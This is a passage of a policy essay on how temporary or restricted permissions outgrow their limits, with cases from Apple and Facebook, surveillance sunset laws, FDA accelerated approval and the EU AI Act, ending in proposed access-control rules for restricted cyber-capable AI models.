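Apple reviews iPhone apps before they appear in its App Store. Companies also need internal apps, for instance to book meeting rooms or test unfinished products, so Apple's Developer Enterprise Program gives them certificates that let them distribute software to their employees without that review.

Facebook used its certificate for employee apps to distribute an app to the public. From 2016, it paid people about $20 a month to install Facebook Research, which collected detailed information from their phones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019). MobileSyrup (2019) reports that the participants were between 13 and 35 years old. By the time this became public, Apple had already banned Onavo, another app that Facebook used to gather data. Distributing Facebook Research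 through the employee channel let Facebook avoid the review that might have stopped it.

The news site TechCrunch exposed the practice on 29 January 2019. Apple had revoked the certificate by the next day, which also disabled the tools Facebook used to test new versions of its apps, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019). Facebook's employees also lost internal apps for transport and ordering lunch, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019). Apple restored Facebook's access within days. Google also admitted breaking the programme's rules, according to ITPro's *Apple strips Facebook of enterprise certificates after ‘Research’ app furore*.

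Apple's rules limited the certificate to employees, but the phones evidently didn't check whether their owners worked for Facebook. The limit depended on Facebook keeping its promise, and for at least two years Apple either didn't notice the breach or didn't act on it. Two of Apple's largest partners broke the rules, which suggests that the problem went beyond one badly run team.

Anthropic can enforce its cap on Red Team users automatically, at least in the Console. Its rule about who may join the team is closer to Apple's, since Anthropic mostly has to take the customer's word for who the members are. Likewise, when a company has permission to use a model internally, Anthropic mostly has to trust it not to pass the model's answers to clients.

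Revocation took effect very quickly once Apple decided on it. In *Apple May Be Facebook's Toughest Regulator*, Vanian (2019) suggested that Apple might be a tougher regulator of Facebook than any government agency. But Facebook used the same certificate for a data-gathering app and a lunch menu, so revoking it affected thousands of employees who had probably never heard of it. A supplier may hesitate to cut off a hospital or power company this way. Separate certificates for separate purposes would have let Apple stop the misuse without disabling everything else. Requiring AI customers to use a separate workspace for restricted work has the same advantage.

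### Facebook's deadline and its exceptions

Facebook let outside apps collect data about a user's friends, who had not installed the app and could not meaningfully consent. In April 2014 it announced it would end this access and gave existing apps a year to adapt. Most outsiders reasonably believed the access had ended in May 2015.

Facebook later told Congress that it had given 61 companies more time before their access ended, 60 of them for six months, according to The Irish News (2018). They included Nike, Spotify, Nissan and the Russian internet company Mail.ru, according to Sophos News' *Facebook gave certain companies special access to customer data* (2018). Another five companies could in theory have accessed friends' data through a Facebook experiment, according to Fortune (2018).

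Facebook gave device makers access through a separate channel from app developers. It listed 52 technology companies, including Apple and several Chinese firms, that it had authorised to build versions of Facebook or its features into their products, according to Computing's *More Facebook commercial data sharing details emerge*. A count of app developers alone would have excluded these companies, much as the published numbers for AI programmes exclude the customers of security products.

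Facebook said it made these arrangements to keep its service working on different devices and to give developers time to comply (Davidson, 2018, *Facebook reveals special data-sharing deals to Congress*). This is a fair reason for some extensions, because an app that suddenly loses a data source may stop working for millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The extensions also weren't creep, since someone at Facebook decided on them.

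Users didn't know about the extensions. The Wall Street Journal reported on customised deals in June 2018, and Facebook named the companies only afterwards, in its answers to a House of Representatives committee, according to Fox Business' *Facebook reveals apps, others that got special access to user data*. The 747 pages of answers reached the committee on 29 June, according to SC Magazine's *Facebook says 61 apps got extensions for collecting user data* (2018). If the six-month extensions ended on time, they had been over for about two and a half years before the public learned of them, so disclosure came too late to limit the access and only let people judge a decision Facebook had made about their data in 2015.

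OpenAI's delay in requiring hardware keys was a similar exception, smaller but public. A developer that lets favoured customers keep an old model or exemption could also make the exception public by announcing how many customers have it and when it ends.

### How closely these cases resemble AI access

People harmed through a restricted AI model may be less likely to know the cause than patients harmed by a medical implant. A patient with a failing hip implant feels pain and goes back to a surgeon, who has a reason to record the problem. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a restricted model. Council surveillance is more like AI access in this respect, because the family being watched doesn't know about it either. In both fields, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that no one is being harmed.

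Fields also differ in how far a mistake can be undone. DePuy could stop selling its hip implant, but a patient who already had one might need a second operation. Facebook could close its interface, but that would not retrieve the friends' data that developers had already copied. A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw than an implant, but the customer keeps any exploits it has already written.

Expanding access can also protect people. A hospital given a good security model could be safer from attack and pose little risk to anyone else, whereas each additional council with surveillance powers could intrude on somebody's privacy, though it might also catch a fraudster. An AI programme that copied the British reform and made every defender wait for an official's signature might prevent some misuse but leave more software unrepaired. The case for a second approver is therefore stronger in the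 tiers that permit attacks on live systems than in those that permit scanning one's own code.

Security clearances are the closest comparison for the problem of hostile applicants, since a foreign spy may seek a clearance just as a criminal may seek a tester's account. The hip implant is the closest comparison for automatic updates, but its design changed over decades, whereas Anthropic's approved users got a new model after five weeks. Yearly reviews would be frequent for a device maker, but if a new AI model came out every five weeks, about ten could be released between reviews.

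These cases are also a biased sample. They are well documented because somebody was harmed or embarrassed, while permissions that stayed within their limits rarely lead to news coverage or congressional inquiries. The ancestry of the ASR XL is hard to interpret alone, since Ardaugh and colleagues chose an implant that had already failed, and a hip with an excellent record might have just as many ancestors. To find out whether long chains of equivalence make devices more dangerous, researchers would need to sample devices at random, trace the ancestry of each and compare their failure rates. The equivalent for AI would be to take a random sample of approved accounts and compare what each can do now with what someone originally agreed to.

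## Do expiry dates stop temporary permissions from becoming permanent?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish no end date for their approvals. Lawmakers often give a temporary power a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless they renew it. Some powers have ended this way, while lawmakers have renewed others for decades. When a major American surveillance law expired in June 2026, the surveillance continued.

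### How an expiry date changes the default

An expiry date changes which side has to win a vote. Suppose a legislature has 100 members and needs 51 votes to pass anything. Forty-five members want to keep a surveillance power, 40 want to end it, and 15 won't vote for either side. A permanent power would continue because its opponents can't pass a repeal, while one with an expiry date would end because its supporters can't pass a renewal.

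The effect is stronger in the United States, where a bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Any one of them can usually keep a permanent power in place by blocking its repeal, or let a temporary one expire by blocking its renewal.

An expiry date can apply to each permission, to the power to grant permissions, or to both. The US order on AI models, for example, limits early government access to 30 days per model, but the order itself has no end date.

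Gersen (2007) pointed out in *Temporary Legislation* that laws that end unless Congress reauthorises them make up a significant part of its work. Supporters of such laws argue that lawmakers can act on early evidence and decide again when they know more. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Her objection is plausible, because a deadline forces a vote without requiring anyone to gather the evidence.

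*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues instead that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on the permanent policy that would replace it, and on whether a few key legislators could accept that replacement. On this view, lawmakers will renew even a disappointing policy if the alternative looks worse.

A temporary law can also change what people do after it ends. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes using temporary laws as nudges. For instance, a short smoking ban might show bar owners that their customers stay. The same process can make a temporary permission hard to end, because people who have organised their work around it will not want to lose it.

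US states have tested sunset clauses on government agencies. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976. Typically, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews it and votes to continue it. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that 36 states had adopted these laws but that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of time and money, and legislatures mostly kept the larger agencies. The reviews may still have been useful, since a review can improve an agency that deserves to continue. But an organisation that adopts sunset reviews probably won't see them end many permissions.

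### Emergency laws in Britain and the United States

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act allowed police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and ministers to bar people from Great Britain. It was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it. In 1983 Lord Jellicoe, who had reviewed the law for the government, recommended removing "Temporary Provisions" from its title, but the replacements of 1984 and 1989 kept the words. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of these powers permanent, 26 years after the first Act.

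The regular votes did end one power, the power to exclude people. Parliament let it lapse in 1998, when ministers no longer wanted it and the Northern Ireland peace process was far advanced.

The US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new deadlines. One of those two let the FBI obtain business records, and the other let investigators follow a suspect from one phone to another without a new court order each time. Congress extended both repeatedly, along with a related power over suspected terrorists who belonged to no group.

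During those renewals, the public did not know that the NSA was using the business records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed this in 2013. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the provisions lapsed briefly before Congress restored them with a ban on bulk collection. Earlier deadlines had produced no such ban, so the leaks probably mattered more than the deadline, though the deadline gave Congress an occasion to act on them.

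The three remaining powers lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a renewal. By then the NSA had shut down the smaller phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection, which made the lapse easier to accept. Investigators could also keep using the expired powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

The UK Coronavirus Act 2020 limited most of its temporary powers to two years. The House of Commons voted on them every six months, but MPs could only keep or reject them as a package. Ministers ended some powers early, and most of the others expired in March 2022. Parliament kept a few that had proved useful, such as wider use of video links in courts.

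Sunset clauses worked better here than in the 1974 Act, but this was also an easier test. The need for the powers had fallen by 2022, and most lockdown rules had been made under a separate public health law from 1984, which stayed in force. Ministers could therefore give up the Coronavirus Act's powers and still be able to impose another lockdown.

### Section 702: the surveillance law that outlived its expiry

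Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each person. If one of those foreigners emails an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI may later search for it using the American's name or address.

The programme has grown despite having expiry dates. HSToday reports an estimated 129,080 targets for 2017. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, gives 268,590 for 2023, 291,824 for 2024 and 349,823 for 2025. The number has risen every year except 2020 since ODNI began reporting it. Some of the growth may be justified, because the number of foreigners worth watching changes with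 world events. But the number of targets nearly tripled between 2017 and 2025, even though the law came up for renewal in that period and Congress renewed it twice.

| Deadline | What Congress did |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2012 | Renewed the law for five years |
| End of 2017 | Extended it briefly, then renewed it to the end of 2023 with new rules on searches |
| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 |
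| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years with 56 changes |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended it for 10 days |
| 30 April 2026 | Extended it for 45 days |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse |

Congress has historically used renewals to amend Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2024 changes, which CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) counts, put new limits on FBI searches but also added international drug trafficking to the subjects of foreign intelligence and widened the range of companies that might have to help. A renewal can therefore expand a power as well as restrict it, and recording only that it was renewed would hide both kinds of change.

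In April 2026, the administration wanted an 18-month FISA renewal without reforms. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports that a dozen House Republicans blocked a five-year bill and 20 blocked the 18-month one, many of them because the FBI could still search Americans' data without a warrant. After two in the morning, the House approved a 10-day extension. The next extension passed the House by 261 votes to 111, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

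The House also passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 with some new limits on searches, but attached a ban on a central bank digital currency. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate voted 47–52 against considering it. Democrats then opposed an extension because they objected to Trump's choice of intelligence director, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). After another failed House vote on 11 June, Section 702 lapsed for the first time since 2008.

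The lapse shows that the expiry date constrained supporters, who couldn't keep the law without winning a vote. It is weaker evidence that Congress had judged the programme inadequate, because some members who helped to block renewal wanted a warrant requirement and others were fighting over a nomination.

### Why collection continued

A special court reviews the programme each year and can approve it for up to 12 months. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that these approvals, and the instructions given to companies under them, remain valid until their own expiry dates. The court last approved the programme on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. When an earlier version of the law lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with one of these instructions, and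 the court ruled that it still had to.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Banner and Backbone, relaying a report by The Intercept, adds that he still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies stopped cooperating. The nine extra months are a reasonable precaution against a sudden loss of intelligence, but they also mean Congress could miss its deadline without finding out what would happen if the programme stopped.

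After March, the government will generally need a court order for each target, supported by evidence that the target is a foreign power or works for one. In 2025, ODNI counted 606 targets under the provisions that require individual orders, compared with about 350,000 under Section 702. Many of the Section 702 targets might not meet the stricter standard. A legislator who dislikes warrantless searches may therefore still prefer them to losing most of the programme, which supports the argument in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*.

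Even a full expiry might not end the surveillance. A week before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees asked the administration to find other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

By November, some supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Members who opposed warrantless searches would have to reject the whole defence bill to stop them. Congress would formally make a new decision, but supporters would not have to win a separate vote on the power itself. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the question as unsettled as of 18 November.

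### Did the deadline or the rules reduce FBI searches?

FBI searches about Americans have fallen much more than collection has. The counts for 2022 to 2025 come from the FBI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the 2021 figure comes from The Hill. Each year in the FBI's counts runs from December to November.

| Year | Searches about Americans | Main change in the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | About 2.9 million | In June, staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, and lawyers had to approve batches of 100 or more searches |
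| 2022 | 119,383 | – |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| 2024 | 5,518 | In April, a new law required approval before every search and banned most searches for evidence of crime alone |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

The first change, in June 2021, required FBI staff to select Section 702 data deliberately if they wanted to search it. Until then, according to the Justice Department, staff with access to the data had searched it by default whenever they used certain databases, sometimes without realising it. The number of searches fell by 96% the following year, but that overstates the effect. CyberScoop reports that 1.9 million of the 2021 searches belonged to one investigation into foreign hackers. Without those, roughly a million searches remain for 2021, and the fall is closer to 88%.

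This large fall came before the 2023 deadline, and the Justice Department presents the rule changes as a response to mistakes its own reviews had found. The rule changes therefore probably caused most of the fall in 2022. The deadline may still have influenced them, because the FBI knew in 2021 that it would soon have to ask Congress for a renewal.

The next two falls are harder to explain. Searches halved in 2023 without a major new rule, while leading Republicans were calling a renewal without further safeguards a "non-starter", according to News 9's *FBI's Warrantless Searches Of Americans' Data Plummeted Following Reforms, Report Finds*. The deadline may have made staff more careful that year. The 90% fall in 2024 coincided with the new law, which Congress passed because the old one was expiring. DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general, notes that several of the new law's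 provisions wrote existing FBI rules into law. The requirement for approval before every search was new.

Writing the rules into law still mattered, because an agency can relax its own rules. CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023) cites a search covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign as an example of what earlier controls failed to prevent. The evidence suggests that internal rules produced the first and largest fall, and that the deadline helped to make some of those rules binding and add others.

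The number of searches had been falling, but it rose by about a third in 2025, with the April 2026 deadline only months away. Some of the rise may be harmless, because searches to find material for court cases, including evidence that prosecutors must give defendants, rose from 113 to 1,081. These could account for up to about half of the increase, though ODNI's count of them includes duplicates.

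The totals may also miss some searches. In March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts pick out Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that use of these filters left searches out of the official count. The court still approved another year of surveillance. The government's deadline for reviewing the ruling for publication passed in September, and the ruling was still secret in the autumn. The FBI's director told Congress that the bureau's searches were over 99% compliant. Lawmakers deciding on a renewal need to know whether that figure includes searches made with the filters, which the public can't check.

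### Drugs approved before the proof is complete

American drug regulation has a different kind of temporary permission, called accelerated approval. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness because it improves a measurement, such as tumour size, that researchers believe predicts a real benefit. The manufacturer then has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA introduced the scheme during the HIV crisis, when people would have died waiting several years for complete proof.

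Under the FDA's accelerated approval, the manufacturer has a deadline for the confirmatory trial, but the approval doesn't end if the trial is late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had incomplete trials, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Four were between five and almost 12 years late, and Medical Economics puts the average delay for the 35 at about 20 months.

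The 35 late cases were 13% of all 278 approvals, but this figure understates how often trials ran late, because many recent trials were not due yet. The FDA had granted 70 of the approvals in 2020 and 2021, according to BioPharma Dive. In a separate study described by HCPLive, 54 of the 100 trials that manufacturers had completed or should have completed by September 2021 were late.

A company already selling a drug has little financial reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials, according to AJMC (2025). Some of those drugs may work well, so the money was not necessarily wasted, but the programmes spent it before anyone could tell whether the drugs worked.

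Even a completed trial may not end a permission quickly. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. The confirmatory trial, whose results appeared in 2019, found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The approval ended in April 2023, so women could receive the drug for 12 years, including more than three years after the trial results appeared.

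The hearing gave the manufacturer a fair chance to challenge the evidence, which matters when a mistaken withdrawal could take an effective drug from patients. But the drug stayed on sale during the dispute, so the manufacturer benefited from every month of delay. The FDA could have reduced the delay by setting a deadline, before approval, for holding a hearing if the trial failed.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Starting the trial early makes it easier to recruit patients, who may be reluctant to risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from their own doctor. Congress also required manufacturers to report their progress about twice a year and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

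This is better than making every approval expire on the trial's due date. A trial for a rare disease may be late simply because there are too few patients, and automatic expiry would punish those patients for the delay. If the trial is already running, the FDA is more likely to get the evidence without threatening to withdraw the drug.

Withdrawals had also become more common before the law changed. In the 2022 figures, 13% of accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal, half of them since January 2021. That is about 18 withdrawals in less than a year and a half, compared with about 18 in the previous 28 years. The FDA and manufacturers could evidently end these permissions faster under the old rules when they chose to.

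### The EU's limit on real-world AI tests

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets developers test certain high-risk AI systems on people in ordinary conditions for a limited time before putting them on the market. For example, an employer might try out software that ranks job applicants. The developer first has to submit a plan to the national authority and normally needs the informed consent of the people in the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.

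The test may last no longer than it needs to, up to a maximum of six months. The developer can extend it once, for up to another six months, by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why. This extension doesn't require a new approval, so the six-month deadline is mostly a duty to give reasons, but the test has to stop at 12 months.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026. Even a test that started that day would not reach its first limit until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how often developers will ask for extensions or whether authorities will question them. Developers could also get around the 12-month limit by presenting a test of a slightly changed system as a new one. To prevent this, authorities will have to compare new plans with old ones.

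### When an expiry date makes a difference

Many temporary permissions outlast their deadlines because people come to depend on them. Let *B* be the benefit of a permission, *H* its expected harm, and *C* the loss caused by ending it once people depend on it. At the start nobody depends on it, so a sensible official grants the permission if *B* > *H*. At the deadline, ending it would also cause *C*, so the same official renews it if *B* + *C* > *H*. If nothing else has changed, the official will renew every permission that was worth granting.

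New evidence may not be enough to change the decision either. Suppose that *B* is 10 and a review raises the estimate of *H* from 6 to 15. The official would refuse a new applicant, because 10 is less than 15. But if ending an existing permission would cause a loss of 8, the official would still renew it, because 10 plus 8 is more than 15.

Unless the politics change, an expiry date therefore has little effect without fresh evidence. The phone-records programme continued past several deadlines while its use was secret, and changed at the first deadline after the leaks. With accelerated approval, the trial is supposed to supply the evidence, so a late trial weakens the arrangement. The evidence has to be due before the decision, and the people deciding have to be able to see it. Monitoring between deadlines, such as the continuous vetting of people with security clearances, can supply some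 of it.

Someone who doesn't benefit from the permission also needs to examine that evidence, because a beneficiary is likely to overestimate *B* and underestimate *H*. In February 2025, for example, the surveillance court refused to let the government start using Section 702 against drug trafficking because two agencies' rules didn't protect Americans' information strictly enough. It approved the plan in April, after the government had corrected the rules. An independent examiner can fail too. A year later, the same court objected to the search filters but still renewed the programme. The court may find it easier to refuse a new activity than one that agencies already rely on.

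Refusing to renew a permission is realistic only if ending it would not cause too much disruption. Parliament could drop most of its coronavirus powers because it had other laws to fall back on, but if Congress ended Section 702, the replacement would be a system that handles a tiny fraction of the targets. In AI programmes, ending one researcher's access is much easier than cutting off a security vendor whose customers depend on that access.

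## What would a scheme that resists unplanned growth look like?

Suppose an AI developer gives 200 water and power companies access to Model A, a restricted model that finds and exploits software flaws. Each company has two accounts, and twelve people review flagged requests every day. A year later, the developer has a stronger Model B, and its product team asks to expand access to a total of 2,000 organisations and give them all the new model. Expanding may well be the right choice, but the ten rules in this section should ensure that someone makes that choice and has the evidence to make it well.

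Several of the rules are routine in computer security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards agency, covers how to grant, check and remove accounts. Other rules draw on proposals for "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon trace the term to their 2025 report.

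### Publish the scope and the conditions for changing it

The developer first publishes what the permission covers on all five dimensions. This could be a single sentence, such as "For twelve months, two named employees at each company may use Model A with reduced safeguards, through the developer's own interface, to find and repair flaws in systems the company owns." Anything else needs a new decision. NIST similarly expects organisations to specify the authorised users and privileges for each account, and to consider the intended use before granting access. British councils' surveillance of minor offences shows what can happen when the permitted uses are vague.

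A precise scope takes work to maintain, because someone has to amend it whenever a company has a sensible new use. Impostors can also use it to work out what to write on the application. This helps them little, since anyone posing as a water company could guess that they should claim to be protecting pumps, and the developer can keep its detection methods secret. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes access levels based on how risky each tool is. NTI wants "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for the users of these tools. Honest applicants need to see the criteria to know whether they qualify.

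Before launch, the developer also sets the conditions for widening and narrowing access. In the invented programme, access can widen after three months in which reviewers saw 95% of flags within a day and 95% of planted attacks reached a reviewer. Planted attacks are known attack sequences that testers send through approved accounts. If either figure falls below 90% for a week, admissions stop. The developer should also specify when restriction ends, for instance when a downloadable model matches Model A in independent tests. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which provides time but needs an exit strategy.

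Developers can commit to thresholds in advance. Ee and Kraprayoon note that developers' safety frameworks already track thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though OpenAI has no known equivalent for the number of users. NIST doesn't supply figures either. It leaves each organisation to set its own review intervals and time limits, so a programme could comply even if it went years between account reviews.

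A developer has to be able to change its conditions because it may choose the wrong ones, much as OpenAI misjudged how people would misuse GPT-3. It can tighten them immediately, but looser conditions should apply only to later requests, so that nobody can lower the standard for a request already under review.

### Approve one model, for a limited time

Each approval would cover only one named model, say Model A. When Model B arrives, a committee compares it with Model A and with the first model each member was approved to use, then decides which groups should have Model B. Everyone else stays on Model A. This follows the principle of least privilege, which NIST describes as giving users only the access they need for their assigned tasks. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber suggests that the rule is workable. Anthropic's extension of its tiers to future models shows why the rule matters.

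Reviewing 200 member companies at half an hour each would take 100 hours for every new model. If the committee decided most cases by group and individually reviewed only the fifth of members who would gain the most dangerous new abilities, the individual reviews would take 20 hours, plus the time needed for the group decisions.

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) proposes that the US government negotiate agreements covering current and future models, so that priority agencies, contractors and other organisations keep access as capabilities advance. This is reasonable because a defender who builds a system around one model needs to know what will replace it. An agreement could instead promise these users early testing of each new model and a decision on access within ten days of its release. They could plan around that date, and the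 developer could still refuse an agency whose logins had just leaked.

Approvals also expire after twelve months unless the member company renews them. To renew, the company reports what it used the model for, how many flaws it repaired and which employees still need accounts. NIST calls for periodic checks that users still need their privileges, and for disabling accounts that have expired, have no owner or have been inactive for a set time. It also calls for software to remove temporary accounts on schedule, not "at the convenience of the system administrator". Evidence of use is worth collecting because some members may never use their access, as happened with many British councils.

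If each renewal takes an hour, 2,000 renewals a year would occupy little more than one full-time employee. But renewal can become a formality, as it has for many laws with expiry dates, so the company's report has to be due before the renewal decision.

More seriously, a water company might miss an email and lose the model during an attack. An expired account could therefore return to ordinary safeguards instead of closing, with one 14-day extension on request. Low use also doesn't prove that a company no longer needs access. NIST distinguishes temporary accounts from rarely used ones that organisations keep for special tasks, and exempts the latter from automatic removal. A company that keeps the model for emergencies could renew its access by using the model in a yearly exercise.

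### Admit only as many accounts as people can review

A cap ties the number of accounts to the time reviewers have:

accounts allowed = daily reviewer minutes ÷ (flags per account per day × minutes per flag)

Twelve reviewers working eight hours have 12 × 8 × 60 = 5,760 minutes a day. If each account produces one flag a day and each flag takes ten minutes to review, the programme can support 576 accounts, or 288 companies with two accounts each.

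| Situation | Human minutes per account per day | Accounts allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One flag per account | 10 | 576 |
| Flags double | 20 | 288 |
| Software handles half the reviews | 5 | 1,152 |
| Flags double and software handles half | 10 | 576 |
| One flag per account, software handles half, and people recheck a tenth of its decisions | 5.5 | 1,047 |

If a stronger model leads people to send riskier requests, flags may rise and the cap may fall even if nobody new joins. Automation can offset this, but the software will dismiss some real misuse. In this example, rechecking a tenth of its decisions lowers the cap by 105 places, a modest reduction given that the checks show how often the software is wrong.

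The formula assumes twelve reviewers on duty every day. With five-day working weeks, that takes about 17 employees. If the developer employed only twelve, the average cap would fall to 411 accounts. Even a correctly staffed programme shouldn't fill every place, because reviewers would then have no time to catch up after a busy day.

A developer could cheat by making its filters less sensitive, because halving the number of flags doubles the cap. This may let real attacks through, so the cap should rise only if planted attacks still reach reviewers as often as before.

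The cap will keep out some organisations that deserve access. R Street's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the strongest tools, the longer attackers can exploit their weaknesses. This is a good reason to hire reviewers quickly. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, 17 reviewers would cost about $4,400 a year for each of the 576 accounts. The developer could charge members for this or cover the cost for those that can't afford it. A lack of money for supervision would not make unsupervised accounts any safer to admit.

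While places are limited, the developer has to choose between applicants. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest giving priority either to companies that protect many others, such as security and cloud providers, or to services whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and energy. Either would be fairer than first come, first served, which favours companies that can spare staff to fill in application forms.

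A cap based on flags suits cybersecurity better than biology. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that keyword filters and output screening work poorly for biological tools because nobody can yet reliably predict biological function. They propose three levels of customer checks, inspired by rules against money laundering. A biology programme could instead base its cap on how many customers its staff can vet and recheck.

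### Keep selling, approving and auditing apart

Sales staff may forward an application but take no part in the decision, and approvers' pay doesn't depend on how many customers they admit. An executive who overrules a refusal has to write down the reason, which goes to the auditor. NIST calls this division of roles separation of duties. It makes it harder for one person to abuse access without colluding with others, and it means that the people who manage access don't manage the audits. For the most dangerous permissions, such as attacking live systems, two approvers should have to agree. NIST suggests rotating such pairs to reduce the risk of collusion.

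OpenAI says that a purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. Anthropic tells Amazon Bedrock customers who want an exemption from its data retention rule to ask their account team. The team might only forward requests, but Anthropic doesn't say who decides. Approvers outside the account team will know less about a customer than its account manager does, which will slow some decisions. They will also still work for a company that profits from approving requests, so outsiders need a way to check their decisions.

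The developer would publish figures every quarter to give outsiders a starting point for checking its claims, which Ee and Kraprayoon observe are harder to verify when access is restricted. The figures would cover how many organisations, accounts and customers of partner products have access, the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals, and the typical wait for a flag review. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Project Glasswing and which flaws partners had fixed, but it made no similar promise about refusals or withdrawals.

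Naming every member could help attackers choose whose login to steal. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricting strong models to a few defenders makes those defenders valuable targets. But the counts can be published without names. A harder problem is that a low refusal rate, like that of the British magistrates, is difficult to interpret unless someone reads the applications.

Each year, an outside auditor picks approved accounts at random, including accounts that have never been flagged. For each account, the auditor checks who uses it, whether the security controls the member declared exist, and whether anyone approved it for the current model. The sample should also include contractors, because a programme's security depends on them as well as on the developer and its partners, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out. Mythos Preview apparently leaked through a contractor. The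 programme may at most double in size between audits.

The nearest published proposal, from IAPS, covers models rather than accounts. IAPS notes that most evaluations of AI cyber capabilities, including those of Mythos, rely mainly on developers' own reports, and it wants the government to be able to assess the models independently. The case for independent checks is at least as strong for access records, which outsiders can't test themselves. An audit costs money and exposes confidential work to another company, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired may go easy on the developer. Limiting the auditor to a single three-year term would reduce that temptation, as would letting it publish its findings directly.

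### Hear appeals and rehearse withdrawals

A refused applicant learns the reason and can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision and who must answer within ten working days. A removed member has the same rights and can use the model with ordinary safeguards during the appeal. This would have helped any honest users who lost access after OpenAI's verification error in August.

Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. This helps a company that forgot a certificate, but may not help one that the first reviewer misjudged, because Anthropic doesn't promise a different reviewer. Applicants for its higher tiers can also use a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it. Explaining refusals could teach impostors to submit better forgeries, so the developer should name the requirement the applicant failed without revealing how staff spotted a fake.

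The last rule is that the developer must have a tested plan for withdrawing access. The plan sets out who can end a member's access and what the member uses afterwards. Within an hour of the decision, the member's sessions end, its keys stop working and any linked cloud accounts lose access to the model. The developer tests this process on volunteers twice a year and times it. NIST calls for disabling accounts within a set time when their users pose a significant risk, and considers close coordination between administrators, lawyers, personnel staff and approvers essential. It describes systems that revoke privileges immediately, without waiting for users to end their sessions.

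A drill would show whether the developer can remove one group's access without cutting off everyone else. Anthropic couldn't do that under the export controls of June 2026, and Apple had a similar problem when it revoked Facebook's certificate. Drills interrupt security work, so volunteers should choose a quiet hour and have an ordinary model ready.

### Rules that would be new to AI programmes

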